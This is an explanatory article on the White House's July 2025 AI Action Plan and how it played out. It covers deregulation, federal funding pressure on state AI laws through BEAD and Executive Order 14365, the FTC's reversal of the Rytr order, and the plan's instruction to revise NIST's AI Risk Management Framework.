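# America's AI Action Plan of July 2025: deregulation, state AI laws and open-weight models

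## How the plan came about and what force it has

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, sets out what President Donald Trump's administration thinks federal agencies should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan gives agencies about a hundred instructions, listed as "recommended policy actions". Some tell agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to weigh a state's AI laws when they award money. Others promote AI models that anyone can download. The plan is not a law, and both supporters and critics have asked how much an administration can achieve this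 way without Congress.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, which binds federal agencies but cannot change a statute. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and directed many agencies to write guidance on AI.

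Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which rescinded a batch of Biden's orders. In the plan, the White House later justified the revocation by claiming that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was an objection more to the rules that might have followed than to the ones Biden had made.

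Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order required the officials in Kratsios's, Sacks's and Rubio's posts to write an action plan and submit it to the president within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The deadline was 22 July. The plan was published a day later, but this does not mean the officials were late, because the deadline was for submitting the plan to Trump.

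Revoking Biden's executive order did not erase the rules and guidance that agencies had already issued under it. In Executive Order 14179, Trump therefore also told his advisers to review all of those actions, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rule-making, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

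(The two January orders are easy to confuse, and some accounts credit the second with revoking Biden's. Trump's own report to Congress, in *House Document 119-28* (2025), names Executive Order 14148.)

### The public comments

On 6 February, OSTP asked the public for ideas for the plan. The notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, came from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. Its wording already leaned towards deregulation, as one stated aim of the plan was to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. The public could comment through 15 March (White House, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025), and in April OSTP published more than 10,000 comments (White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

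Most of the comments came from individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. It found that nearly all of the individuals were worried about developers training AI on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright or propose the national privacy law that many organisations wanted.

Concern about state AI laws came mainly from businesses. In an early look at the comments, the law firm Mintz (2025) listed federal preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law, among the themes. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, noted that several major companies had complained of a "patchwork" of state rules, and that the plan's instruction on state funding closely matched their recommendations. The comments' influence on this point is hard to judge,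 because Kratsios and Sacks were by then supporting a much stronger measure in Congress.

### The moratorium and its defeat

That measure was a ten-year limit on state AI regulation, usually called the moratorium. House Republicans put it into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025 on a party-line vote. According to PolitiFact, the section was about 450 words long and would have stopped states from enforcing any law that limited or restricted AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote on 3 June that she had not known about the section and would have voted no if she had.

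The Senate was handling the bill through budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass it. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, senators can strike out provisions that have no real bearing on the budget, and a plain ban on state laws was an obvious target. The ban's backers, led by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore made it a condition of federal funding, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. States would have to hold off enforcing their AI laws if they wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program for the states.

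The bill added only $500 million to BEAD, but the Institute for Law & AI (2025) concluded that a court would most likely read the text as putting the program's whole $42.45 billion at risk. On that reading, a state could have lost broadband funding because of an AI law such as one on deepfakes.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the office of Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about its effect on state laws protecting children online, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove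 the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

Fewer senators opposed preemption itself than the 99-1 margin suggests. Cruz voted to strike the text after his compromise failed, and Cantwell said the result left room for a federal framework. The vote was still a clear defeat for the White House, since Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named Kratsios and Sacks among the moratorium's supporters. Three weeks later, both men signed a plan that used federal money, rather than a statute, to discourage state AI laws.

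### What the plan contains

The plan has three parts, which it calls pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers regulation, research, and the use of AI by business and government. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, electricity, chip factories and the workers to build them. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers exports, export controls and national security risks. The plan contains no proposals for new laws. Dean Ball, who worked on it, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that it set out steps agencies could take over one to three years with "existing funding and statutory authorities".

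Published counts of those steps differ. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST 2026) gives "over 90" and says it is named in more than 25 of them. *The AI Action Plan*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, gives 103. The White House did not number its instructions, so any total depends on what one counts. The text has 103 bullet points under the heading "recommended policy actions", with 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. One of them, on national security evaluations, appears twice, so 102 are distinct. Some bullets contain several tasks, and closely related ones could be merged. The count of 103 is consistent with NIST's "over 90".

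The instructions on regulation, state laws and open models are all in the first three sections of the first pillar. Two of the agencies involved are independent regulators: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. IAPP found it surprising that a White House plan included them.

| Subject | What the White House asks for | Lead agency |
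|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Ask the public which regulations hinder AI; revise or repeal rules and guidance that do so unnecessarily | OSTP for the public request, OMB for the review |
| State funding | Consider a state's AI regulation when awarding AI-related discretionary funding, and limit the money if that regulation may make it less effective | OMB |
| FCC review of state laws | Evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with the FCC's work under the Communications Act of 1934 | FCC |
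| FTC cases | Review investigations begun under Biden, and all final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, for undue burdens on AI | No lead agency in the text |
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guidance | Remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Open models | Widen researchers' and startups' access to computing power; encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models | Several; the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) leads on smaller businesses |

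In the table, discretionary funding means federal money whose recipients an agency chooses within limits set by Congress, unlike money allotted by a formula in a statute. Open models include open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download and run. They also include open-source models, which come with more of what is needed to study and rebuild them, such as code or training data. The White House treats both kinds together and leaves developers to decide whether a release is open or closed.

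### What a recommended policy action can do

On the day of the plan's release, Trump also signed three executive orders, on ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. Unlike the plan, these orders bind agencies. IAPP classed the plan as an advisory document without force of law, and the law firm Latham & Watkins advised that it does not formally require agencies to act. None of the three orders carried out the instructions in the table.

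Agencies have good reason to follow the plan, since OMB reviews their budgets and the president can dismiss most of the people who run them. But the plan's recommended policy actions give agencies no new powers, so an agency can carry out each one only as far as existing law allows.

NIST has the easiest task because it wrote the AI RMF as voluntary guidance and can rewrite it without asking Congress. Agencies can usually withdraw their own policy statements quickly too. Repealing a regulation takes longer because the agency normally has to propose the change, take public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. If a statute requires the rule, the agency cannot repeal it unless Congress changes the statute. Changing the FTC's consent orders in settled cases, as IAPP pointed out, is a complex process that involves judges.

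The plan has even less power over state laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two ways federal law can displace them. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation says so. It is implied when Congress's intention follows from the structure and purpose of federal law, for instance because nobody could comply with both the federal and the state rule. In both cases, courts look for the purpose of Congress. The plan is neither a statute nor a regulation, so its publication in July 2025 did not change the validity of any state AI law.

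This is why the instruction to the FCC matters more than its mild verb, "evaluate", suggests. A federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. It is doubtful that Congress has done so for AI. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (2025) that the FCC's powers cover telephone lines, radio spectrum and cable television, and that courts have repeatedly stopped it from reaching beyond them. The ACLU opposes the plan's approach to state laws, but those who expected the funding instruction to succeed also thought the FCC route would be harder.

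### "Consistent with applicable law"

The plan tells OMB to work with agencies to ensure that they take a state's AI regulation into account in funding decisions, in a way "consistent with applicable law". Nearly every presidential directive includes this phrase, but here it determines most of what the instruction can do, because agencies can consider a state's AI regulation only as far as the law allows.

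The statute that created a funding program determines whether an agency can consider a state's AI laws, and the plan cannot add a condition that the statute does not allow. If Congress divides a program's money among the states by population, the agency has no discretion and cannot lawfully pay a state less because of its AI laws. An agency that Congress has told to fund the most promising trials of AI in hospitals could have grounds to consider a state law that forbids the use of such tools, since the law might well affect whether a trial there would succeed. The same state's law on deepfakes in elections would have no such connection to the trial.

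The Constitution sets further limits. Legal experts told Axios that its Spending Clause gives Congress, not the executive branch, power over federal funds. Even Congress must give states clear notice of a condition when it provides the money, and the condition must relate to the money's purpose and not coerce the states. The American Action Forum cited *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, which covers health care for poorer people, by threatening to take away all their federal Medicaid funds.

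Venzke thought that the plan could fail the tests of notice and purpose, because he read it as attaching a new condition to grants that states had already accepted. He also worried about how broadly "AI-related" might be interpreted, perhaps to include school technology or rural broadband. The text does not settle either point. It does not list programs or define a burdensome law, and it threatens funding but also promises not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

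One interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* was more confident, and expected AI conditions on new funding opportunities to survive a state's challenge. The two views are closer than they seem, because the objection about notice applies to grants a state is already spending, not to new ones whose terms it can read before applying. Whether the conditions are relevant to the grant's purpose, and whether the particular statute authorizes the agency to impose them, would still be open to argument. Trump's advisers had evidently not resolved the matter by December 2025, when he asked agencies in Executive Order 14365 to "determine whether" they may place such conditions on their grants, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

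IAPP suggested that the instruction might serve as a warning to state legislators even if it applied to no existing program. But Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Construction Dive that without Congress the executive branch has only limited power to make states change their laws. Whatever agencies do under the plan is also easy to reverse, as even the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a favourable assessment from a free-market think tank, acknowledged. Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature, and a later president could withdraw the plan just as quickly.

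## State AI laws and federal money

In the plan, the White House promised to respect states' "prudent laws" but did not define them. This promise can conflict with the plan's instruction to give a state less money if its laws "hinder the effectiveness" of a grant, since a law that most people would call prudent might still do that. Suppose a state requires a caseworker to review every decision by an AI system to deny someone benefits, and then applies for a federal grant to automate such decisions. The reviews would make the project slower and more expensive, so the federal agency awarding the grant would have a reason to give the state less money. The promise to respect prudent laws would also give the agency a reason to leave the state's law alone, and the plan has no rule for which reason takes priority.

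Like Venzke, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objected that it was unclear what funding was at risk, according to TechTarget. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in its annotated copy of the plan, *Noteworthy* (2025), that he expected the funding at risk to grow as the government adopted more AI.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump made the idea much more concrete on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Trump did not define "onerous" either, but he told Commerce to include at least those laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information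 in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

A state with a law on the list would lose access to non-deployment funds, the roughly $21 billion of BEAD money left after states' first plans for building broadband networks. The order goes further than the plan in two ways. Under the plan, OMB was to ask whether a state's rules might make a particular award less effective, whereas under the order a listed law is enough, whatever its effect on broadband. The plan also concerned discretionary funding, but BEAD is mostly not discretionary, because Congress divided the money by a formula based largely on how many homes and businesses in each state lacked service.

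For discretionary grants, Trump only asked agencies to determine whether they may impose conditions, and he set no deadline. The conditions would require states not to enact conflicting AI laws or, if they already have them, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant runs.

The order's closest equivalent to the plan's "prudent laws" is a short list of subjects that Trump's advisers must leave to the states when they draft a bill for Congress. It covers child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so the order does not prevent Commerce from listing a child safety law as onerous.

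| Task in the order | Who | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states over AI laws | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| List onerous state laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | No list known by early December |
| Set the conditions for remaining BEAD money | Commerce, through NTIA | 11 March 2026 | No AI condition known by early December |
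| Explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state AI laws | FTC | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts state laws | FCC | 90 days after Commerce's list | Deadline depends on the missing list |
| Recommend a preemption bill to Congress | White House advisers | No date | Framework on 20 March |

### What happened to the broadband money

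Six weeks after the 11 March deadline, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the agencies had neither completed nor announced any of the three tasks due that day. It pointed out that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that would hold up in court.

In March, Commerce postponed its guidance on all the non-deployment funds, so even states without AI laws had to wait. Many states had plans for the money. At NTIA's spring listening sessions, participants discussed digital literacy, devices and the cost of service. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wanted some of the money for precision farming, and Representative Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, supported upgrades to 911 systems.

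Hudson chaired a hearing on 30 June at which lawmakers questioned Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA. She promised guidance on the funds "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On the AI condition, she said that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision". She added that whatever NTIA produced would comply with the law.

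NTIA's notice of 3 September dealt mainly with construction. States could propose new projects for places that earlier rounds had missed, for example because federal maps had changed or another program's provider had defaulted. NTIA left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), and did not announce how much of the $21 billion the new round would take. This matters for the AI condition because the order's automatic exclusion covers only non-deployment funds, and it is unclear whether money that goes back into construction still counts as non-deployment funding. If it does not, the new round will reduce the amount NTIA can withhold over state AI laws.

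The day after the notice, NTIA said that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of the month, six senators from both parties were asking for the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). States received lists of possible locations for the new round in November and have about three months to settle challenges to them, so the round will run well into 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*).

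As far as is publicly known, Commerce had not published its list by early December 2026, and no state had lost money over an AI law. Some Democrats suspected that politics had slowed payments. At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán of California noted that NTIA had approved every state's final plan except those of California and Illinois, two of the most Democratic states. Roth denied that anyone had told her to delay California's plan or that she was holding the state to a different standard. NTIA had approved both plans by early September.

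California's BEAD money came with a condition on state law, though not on AI law. NTIA had added Condition 50 to the BEAD terms in November 2025. According to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the condition requires a state to stop enforcing certain broadband rules against participating companies, even outside BEAD-funded projects. The rules include net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally.

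In November 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people to broadband but also sent a letter disputing the condition (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state's utilities commission argued that it cannot waive duties that state law imposes on it. NTIA replied that the published terms are the whole agreement. A condition on AI laws might lead to a similar dispute. A state could take the money, keep its law and argue with the federal government over what it had agreed to.

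### Would an AI condition survive in court?

California is a useful test case because it has a law on frontier AI, the most capable models. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Commerce could list the law as onerous if it thinks that requiring these disclosures violates the First Amendment. Suppose Commerce lists it and NTIA then refuses California its share of the non-deployment funds.

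California would first object that NTIA has no power to do this. In the 2021 infrastructure law that created BEAD, Congress listed what states may spend the money on and did not mention AI regulation. It also let the head of NTIA approve other uses that advance the program's goals, but NTIA would have to stretch that power over spending to cover state legislation. Trump seems to have anticipated the problem, since he told Commerce to exclude states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

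If NTIA overcame this objection, a court would apply the tests from *South Dakota v. Dole*, the 1987 Supreme Court case that set out the modern limits on conditions for federal grants. Congress had told states to raise their drinking age to 21 or lose 5% of their federal highway money. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. Three of the tests matter most here.

**Clear notice.** Congress wrote the drinking-age condition into a statute, whereas states joined BEAD under a law that did not mention AI. NTIA could reply that it has not yet released the non-deployment funds, and that California would see the new terms before accepting any. California could answer that the formula had already given it a share, so NTIA would be changing the terms partway through the program.

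**Relatedness.** In *Dole*, the Court found a connection between the condition and the grant because young people were driving to neighbouring states with lower drinking ages, and safe travel is a main purpose of highway spending. The administration's case for a similar connection rests on Roth's "symbiotic relationship". Presumably, the argument is that people want fast internet partly to use AI, so state laws that hold back AI products reduce demand for broadband and make new networks less profitable.

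This reasoning fits SB 53 badly, because the law applies to a handful of large developers and does not stop anyone in rural California from using their products. The case that Condition 50 is related is much stronger, because net neutrality rules govern the same companies that build the networks. If a possible effect on demand for the internet were enough, NTIA could also condition funding on state laws about online shopping or video games.

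The order creates a further difficulty because Trump used it to require Commerce to explain in its notice how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD. This settled the answer before the department studied the question, while Roth told Congress that she would not "prejudge outcomes". Still, a state would be unwise to rely on relatedness alone, because the link the Court accepted in *Dole* was fairly loose and judges have rarely struck down a condition on this ground.

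**Coercion.** In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the Medicaid case, the threatened money made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget. South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. After its construction award, California has a little over $400 million left from its original BEAD allotment of about $1.86 billion, and the state spends more than $300 billion a year. Losing the remainder would hurt its broadband plans, but a court is unlikely to find that the state had no real choice.

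At the June hearing, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth that the infrastructure law "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She has co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, also opposes such a condition. Matsui's point is probably the states' best argument, because a judge would only have to decide whether Congress gave NTIA this power, not how closely AI and broadband are connected. No court has ruled on this because there is no condition yet for a state to challenge.

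### Lawsuits and federal agencies

Trump also wanted to challenge state laws directly. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the Justice Department's task force on 9 January 2026. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* reported that the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department to identify targets.

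One ground Trump suggested for these suits is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the public. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would have a similar defence.

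Colorado's AI Act was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. Colorado passed it in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Trump argued that it might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. The act was challenged in court, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026, so courts can no longer settle much about the text Trump objected to through those suits.

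The FTC's task rests on the same argument about false results. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. According to this argument, a state law that makes a developer change a model's truthful answers forces the developer to deceive its users, so federal law preempts it. This assumes that the original answers were truthful. But a model's estimate that an applicant will repay a loan is a prediction, and adjusting it is not obviously a lie. A developer could also comply with both laws by telling users about the adjustment. The statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July would be the agency's opinion of the law, which courts do not have to follow.

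The FCC has had the least to do so far. In the order, Trump went beyond the evaluation requested in the plan and asked for a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 would be an obvious target. But the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list, and even then the doubts about the FCC's authority over AI would remain.

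### The states and Congress

The threat of losing money has not stopped states from legislating. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states had already adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025 by July, when the plan was released. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. About a week after Trump signed the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, another law on the safety of frontier models. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

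The administration may still have influenced state legislation. Axios reported that the White House had intervened in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. The White House needs no legal authority to call a state legislator, and a count of new laws would not show whether sponsors had weakened or dropped bills as a result.

Supporters of a single national standard have a serious argument that does not depend on the order's legal theories. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so 50 sets of rules would each raise legal questions about the same product. A large company can hire lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to afford them, which is why Trump mentioned start-ups. If a developer finds it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislature in effect makes policy for people who cannot vote for it. The argument is weaker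 when there is no national standard to replace the state laws. Removing SB 53 today would simplify compliance, but nobody would then require those disclosures in California.

Only Congress can resolve this fully, and Trump acknowledged in the order that his administration must work with it. The White House published a four-page legislative framework on 20 March. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a detailed plan, and expected Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bipartisan bill.

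In June, two House members, one from each party, proposed the draft bill described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. This ban is much narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, because it would last three years rather than ten and would replace the state laws with federal duties.

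By December the main proposals on frontier AI had moved away from preemption. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act so that federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would stand. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would do the same. All three would create a federal regulator inside the Commerce Department, which Trump had told to list the states' onerous laws. None had become law.

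## Federal rules and the NIST risk framework

The administration has more freedom to change federal rules than state laws. The plan calls for an OSTP request for public input, an OMB-led effort to repeal rules, and a review of the FTC's past cases.

### The search for rules that hinder AI

OSTP published its request on 26 September 2025 and gave the public until 27 October to reply. The request was more cautious than the plan, in which the White House had warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy. *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver the benefits of AI, and that suitable rules help the public trust AI.

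OSTP's main argument was that most federal rules date from before modern AI and assume that people do the work. A road safety rule may assume a human driver. Rules for medical devices assume that manufacturers update their products in separate steps, so they are poorly suited to a diagnostic system that changes continuously. Such rules can hold back AI even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

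The remedy depends on the problem. If a rule fits AI badly but its aim is still sound, the agency may be able to grant a waiver or run a pilot program. If a statute requires a person to make a decision, Congress may have to amend it. If companies cannot tell whether a rule covers AI, they need more guidance, which barely counts as deregulation. OSTP also asked about organisational problems, such as officials who do not know they can grant waivers.

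Only OSTP's remaining category, rules that target AI directly, matches the usual idea of red tape. OSTP's example was guidance that stops federal employees from using AI on their work computers. Withdrawing such guidance might help companies that sell AI to the government but would not change what a developer may build. Congress and the agencies had written few rules specifically for AI developers, so there was little of this kind to repeal.

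Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised OSTP for asking and strongly supported the plan. EPIC, a privacy group, rejected the idea that existing laws are a hindrance and called them a necessary protection. OSTP asked how to change rules while preserving their purpose, but in its six questions it did not ask which rules protect people from AI and should stay. The replies were therefore likely to be better evidence of the rules' burdens than of their benefits. OSTP also said that a reply would not commit the government to anything.

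OMB's task is much broader, covering regulations, memoranda, guidance, policy statements and agreements between agencies that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The plan ties this work to Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, which requires agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for every new one. The White House set no deadline or target for AI-related repeals and did not ask OMB to publish a list of them. This makes progress hard to measure, since an agency can withdraw a document without mentioning the plan, and a repeal that helps AI might have happened anyway under the executive order.

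In April 2025, three months before the plan came out, OMB replaced the two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The White House cited this in the plan as an example of reducing "onerous rules". The memoranda applied to federal agencies, so the change affected private developers mainly as suppliers.

### The FTC and Rytr

As a result of its review, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first action to implement the plan.

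The FTC had brought the case in September 2024, during a campaign against deceptive uses of AI. Rytr's tool could write customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on offering any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the order in December 2024, with Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. A year later Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador voted 2-0 to set the order aside.

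The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation of the law. It based this conclusion on the complaint itself and did not rely on new facts about Rytr.

The complaint's first charge was that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people. The commissioners recognised three grounds for such liability: supplying misleading marketing material, selling something inherently deceptive, or having reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. They found that none applied. Rytr's tool could produce an honest first draft for a customer to edit, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published the reviews. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

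The second charge was unfairness. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The commissioners found that the complaint did not adequately allege injury, and thought it had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

Their point about knowledge is strong, because the complaint did not fully connect generating a review with deceiving someone with it. The comparison with pencils is less convincing. A subscriber who generates a thousand reviews is unlikely to have bought a thousand products, and Rytr had the records. Because the company settled, no judge decided whether those records should have made it suspicious.

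The plan played a limited part in this reasoning because the commissioners had decided that Rytr broke no law. They concluded that the order protected nobody and that any burden it placed on AI was therefore undue. They did not have to consider the harder case, in which a company has broken the law but the order against it slows its work on AI. The FTC said it would continue to pursue companies that use AI to deceive, or that deceive customers about what their AI can do, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

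The plan can have more influence than its legal status suggests. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but the FTC, an independent agency, treated one as an instruction. The commissioners wrote that the plan "requires" the review, and the FTC announced that the old order had burdened AI "in violation of" the plan.

The Rytr order was also procedurally easy to reopen. The FTC had issued it itself and could reopen it in the public interest, although IAPP had warned that changing consent orders involves judges. Because Rytr consented, the agency could skip the usual notice and 30-day reply period. An order from a federal court would be harder to undo. The other half of the review, on investigations begun under Biden, is hard to follow from outside because the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential.

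### What the AI RMF asks of its users

The plan's instruction to NIST concerns guidance, not a rule. In 2020 Congress directed the agency to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to the document.

The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that wants to use AI to screen job applications would govern the risks by deciding who is responsible for the system and who can stop its use. It would map them by working out what the system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. It would then measure the problems it has identified, for instance by testing whether the system rejects qualified older applicants more often than younger ones. It would manage the risks by deciding whether to fix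 the system, limit its use or drop it. Governing continues throughout, while the other functions apply to particular systems and stages.

NIST divides each function into short statements of what an organisation should achieve. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve these outcomes, and users can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The wording of voluntary guidance still matters because others can attach consequences to it. A customer can write the AI RMF into a contract, and a company facing a lawsuit can point to it as evidence that it took reasonable care. Some states have also tied legal defences to NIST's guidance. Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered companies a defence that depended partly on following the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable standard, but the state replaced the act before its main duties took effect. Texas's AI law, which took effect in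 January 2026, has a similar defence that refers to the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF from July 2024. When a law refers to the latest version of a document, NIST can change what qualifies for the defence by revising the document, without a vote in the state legislature.

### The three subjects in the text

The White House wanted NIST to stop mentioning three subjects in the AI RMF: climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, confirmed this and also found no use of "disinformation", "climate" or "climate change". Read literally, the instruction therefore requires no deletions on misinformation or climate change.

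The text covers related matters. The Generative AI Profile covers more of them and describes 12 risks of systems that produce text, images and other content.

| Subject named in the plan | AI RMF (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No mention | "Information integrity" is one of the 12 risks and includes misinformation campaigns |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Govern 3 names all three as workforce priorities; Govern 3.1 asks for a diverse team; the summary mentions "inclusive economic growth" and "inequitable" outcomes | Harmful bias is one of the 12 risks |
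| Climate change | No mention, but the summary includes harm to the environment and the planet, and Measure 2.12 asks users to assess environmental impact | Environmental impacts are one of the 12 risks |

The plan names only the AI RMF, so unless the White House meant to include the Profile, it asked NIST to remove a word that the framework does not contain.

The instruction's effect depends on what NIST deletes. NIST could cut "inclusive" from its sentence about economic growth without affecting anyone's work. Removing Govern 3 would have some effect, because the company with the hiring system would lose a recommendation about who should take part in its decisions, though some companies would still choose diverse teams without it.

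Removing Measure 2.11, which calls for users to evaluate fairness and bias, would be a much bigger change, because the company might then never test how its system treats older applicants. The White House did not ask for this, and harmful bias is not on its list. Such bias is often a technical fault. A skin cancer model trained mostly on pictures of pale skin may miss the disease on dark skin, and a doctor needs to know that whatever they think of diversity programs. Removing the measure would not protect the employer either, since laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply.

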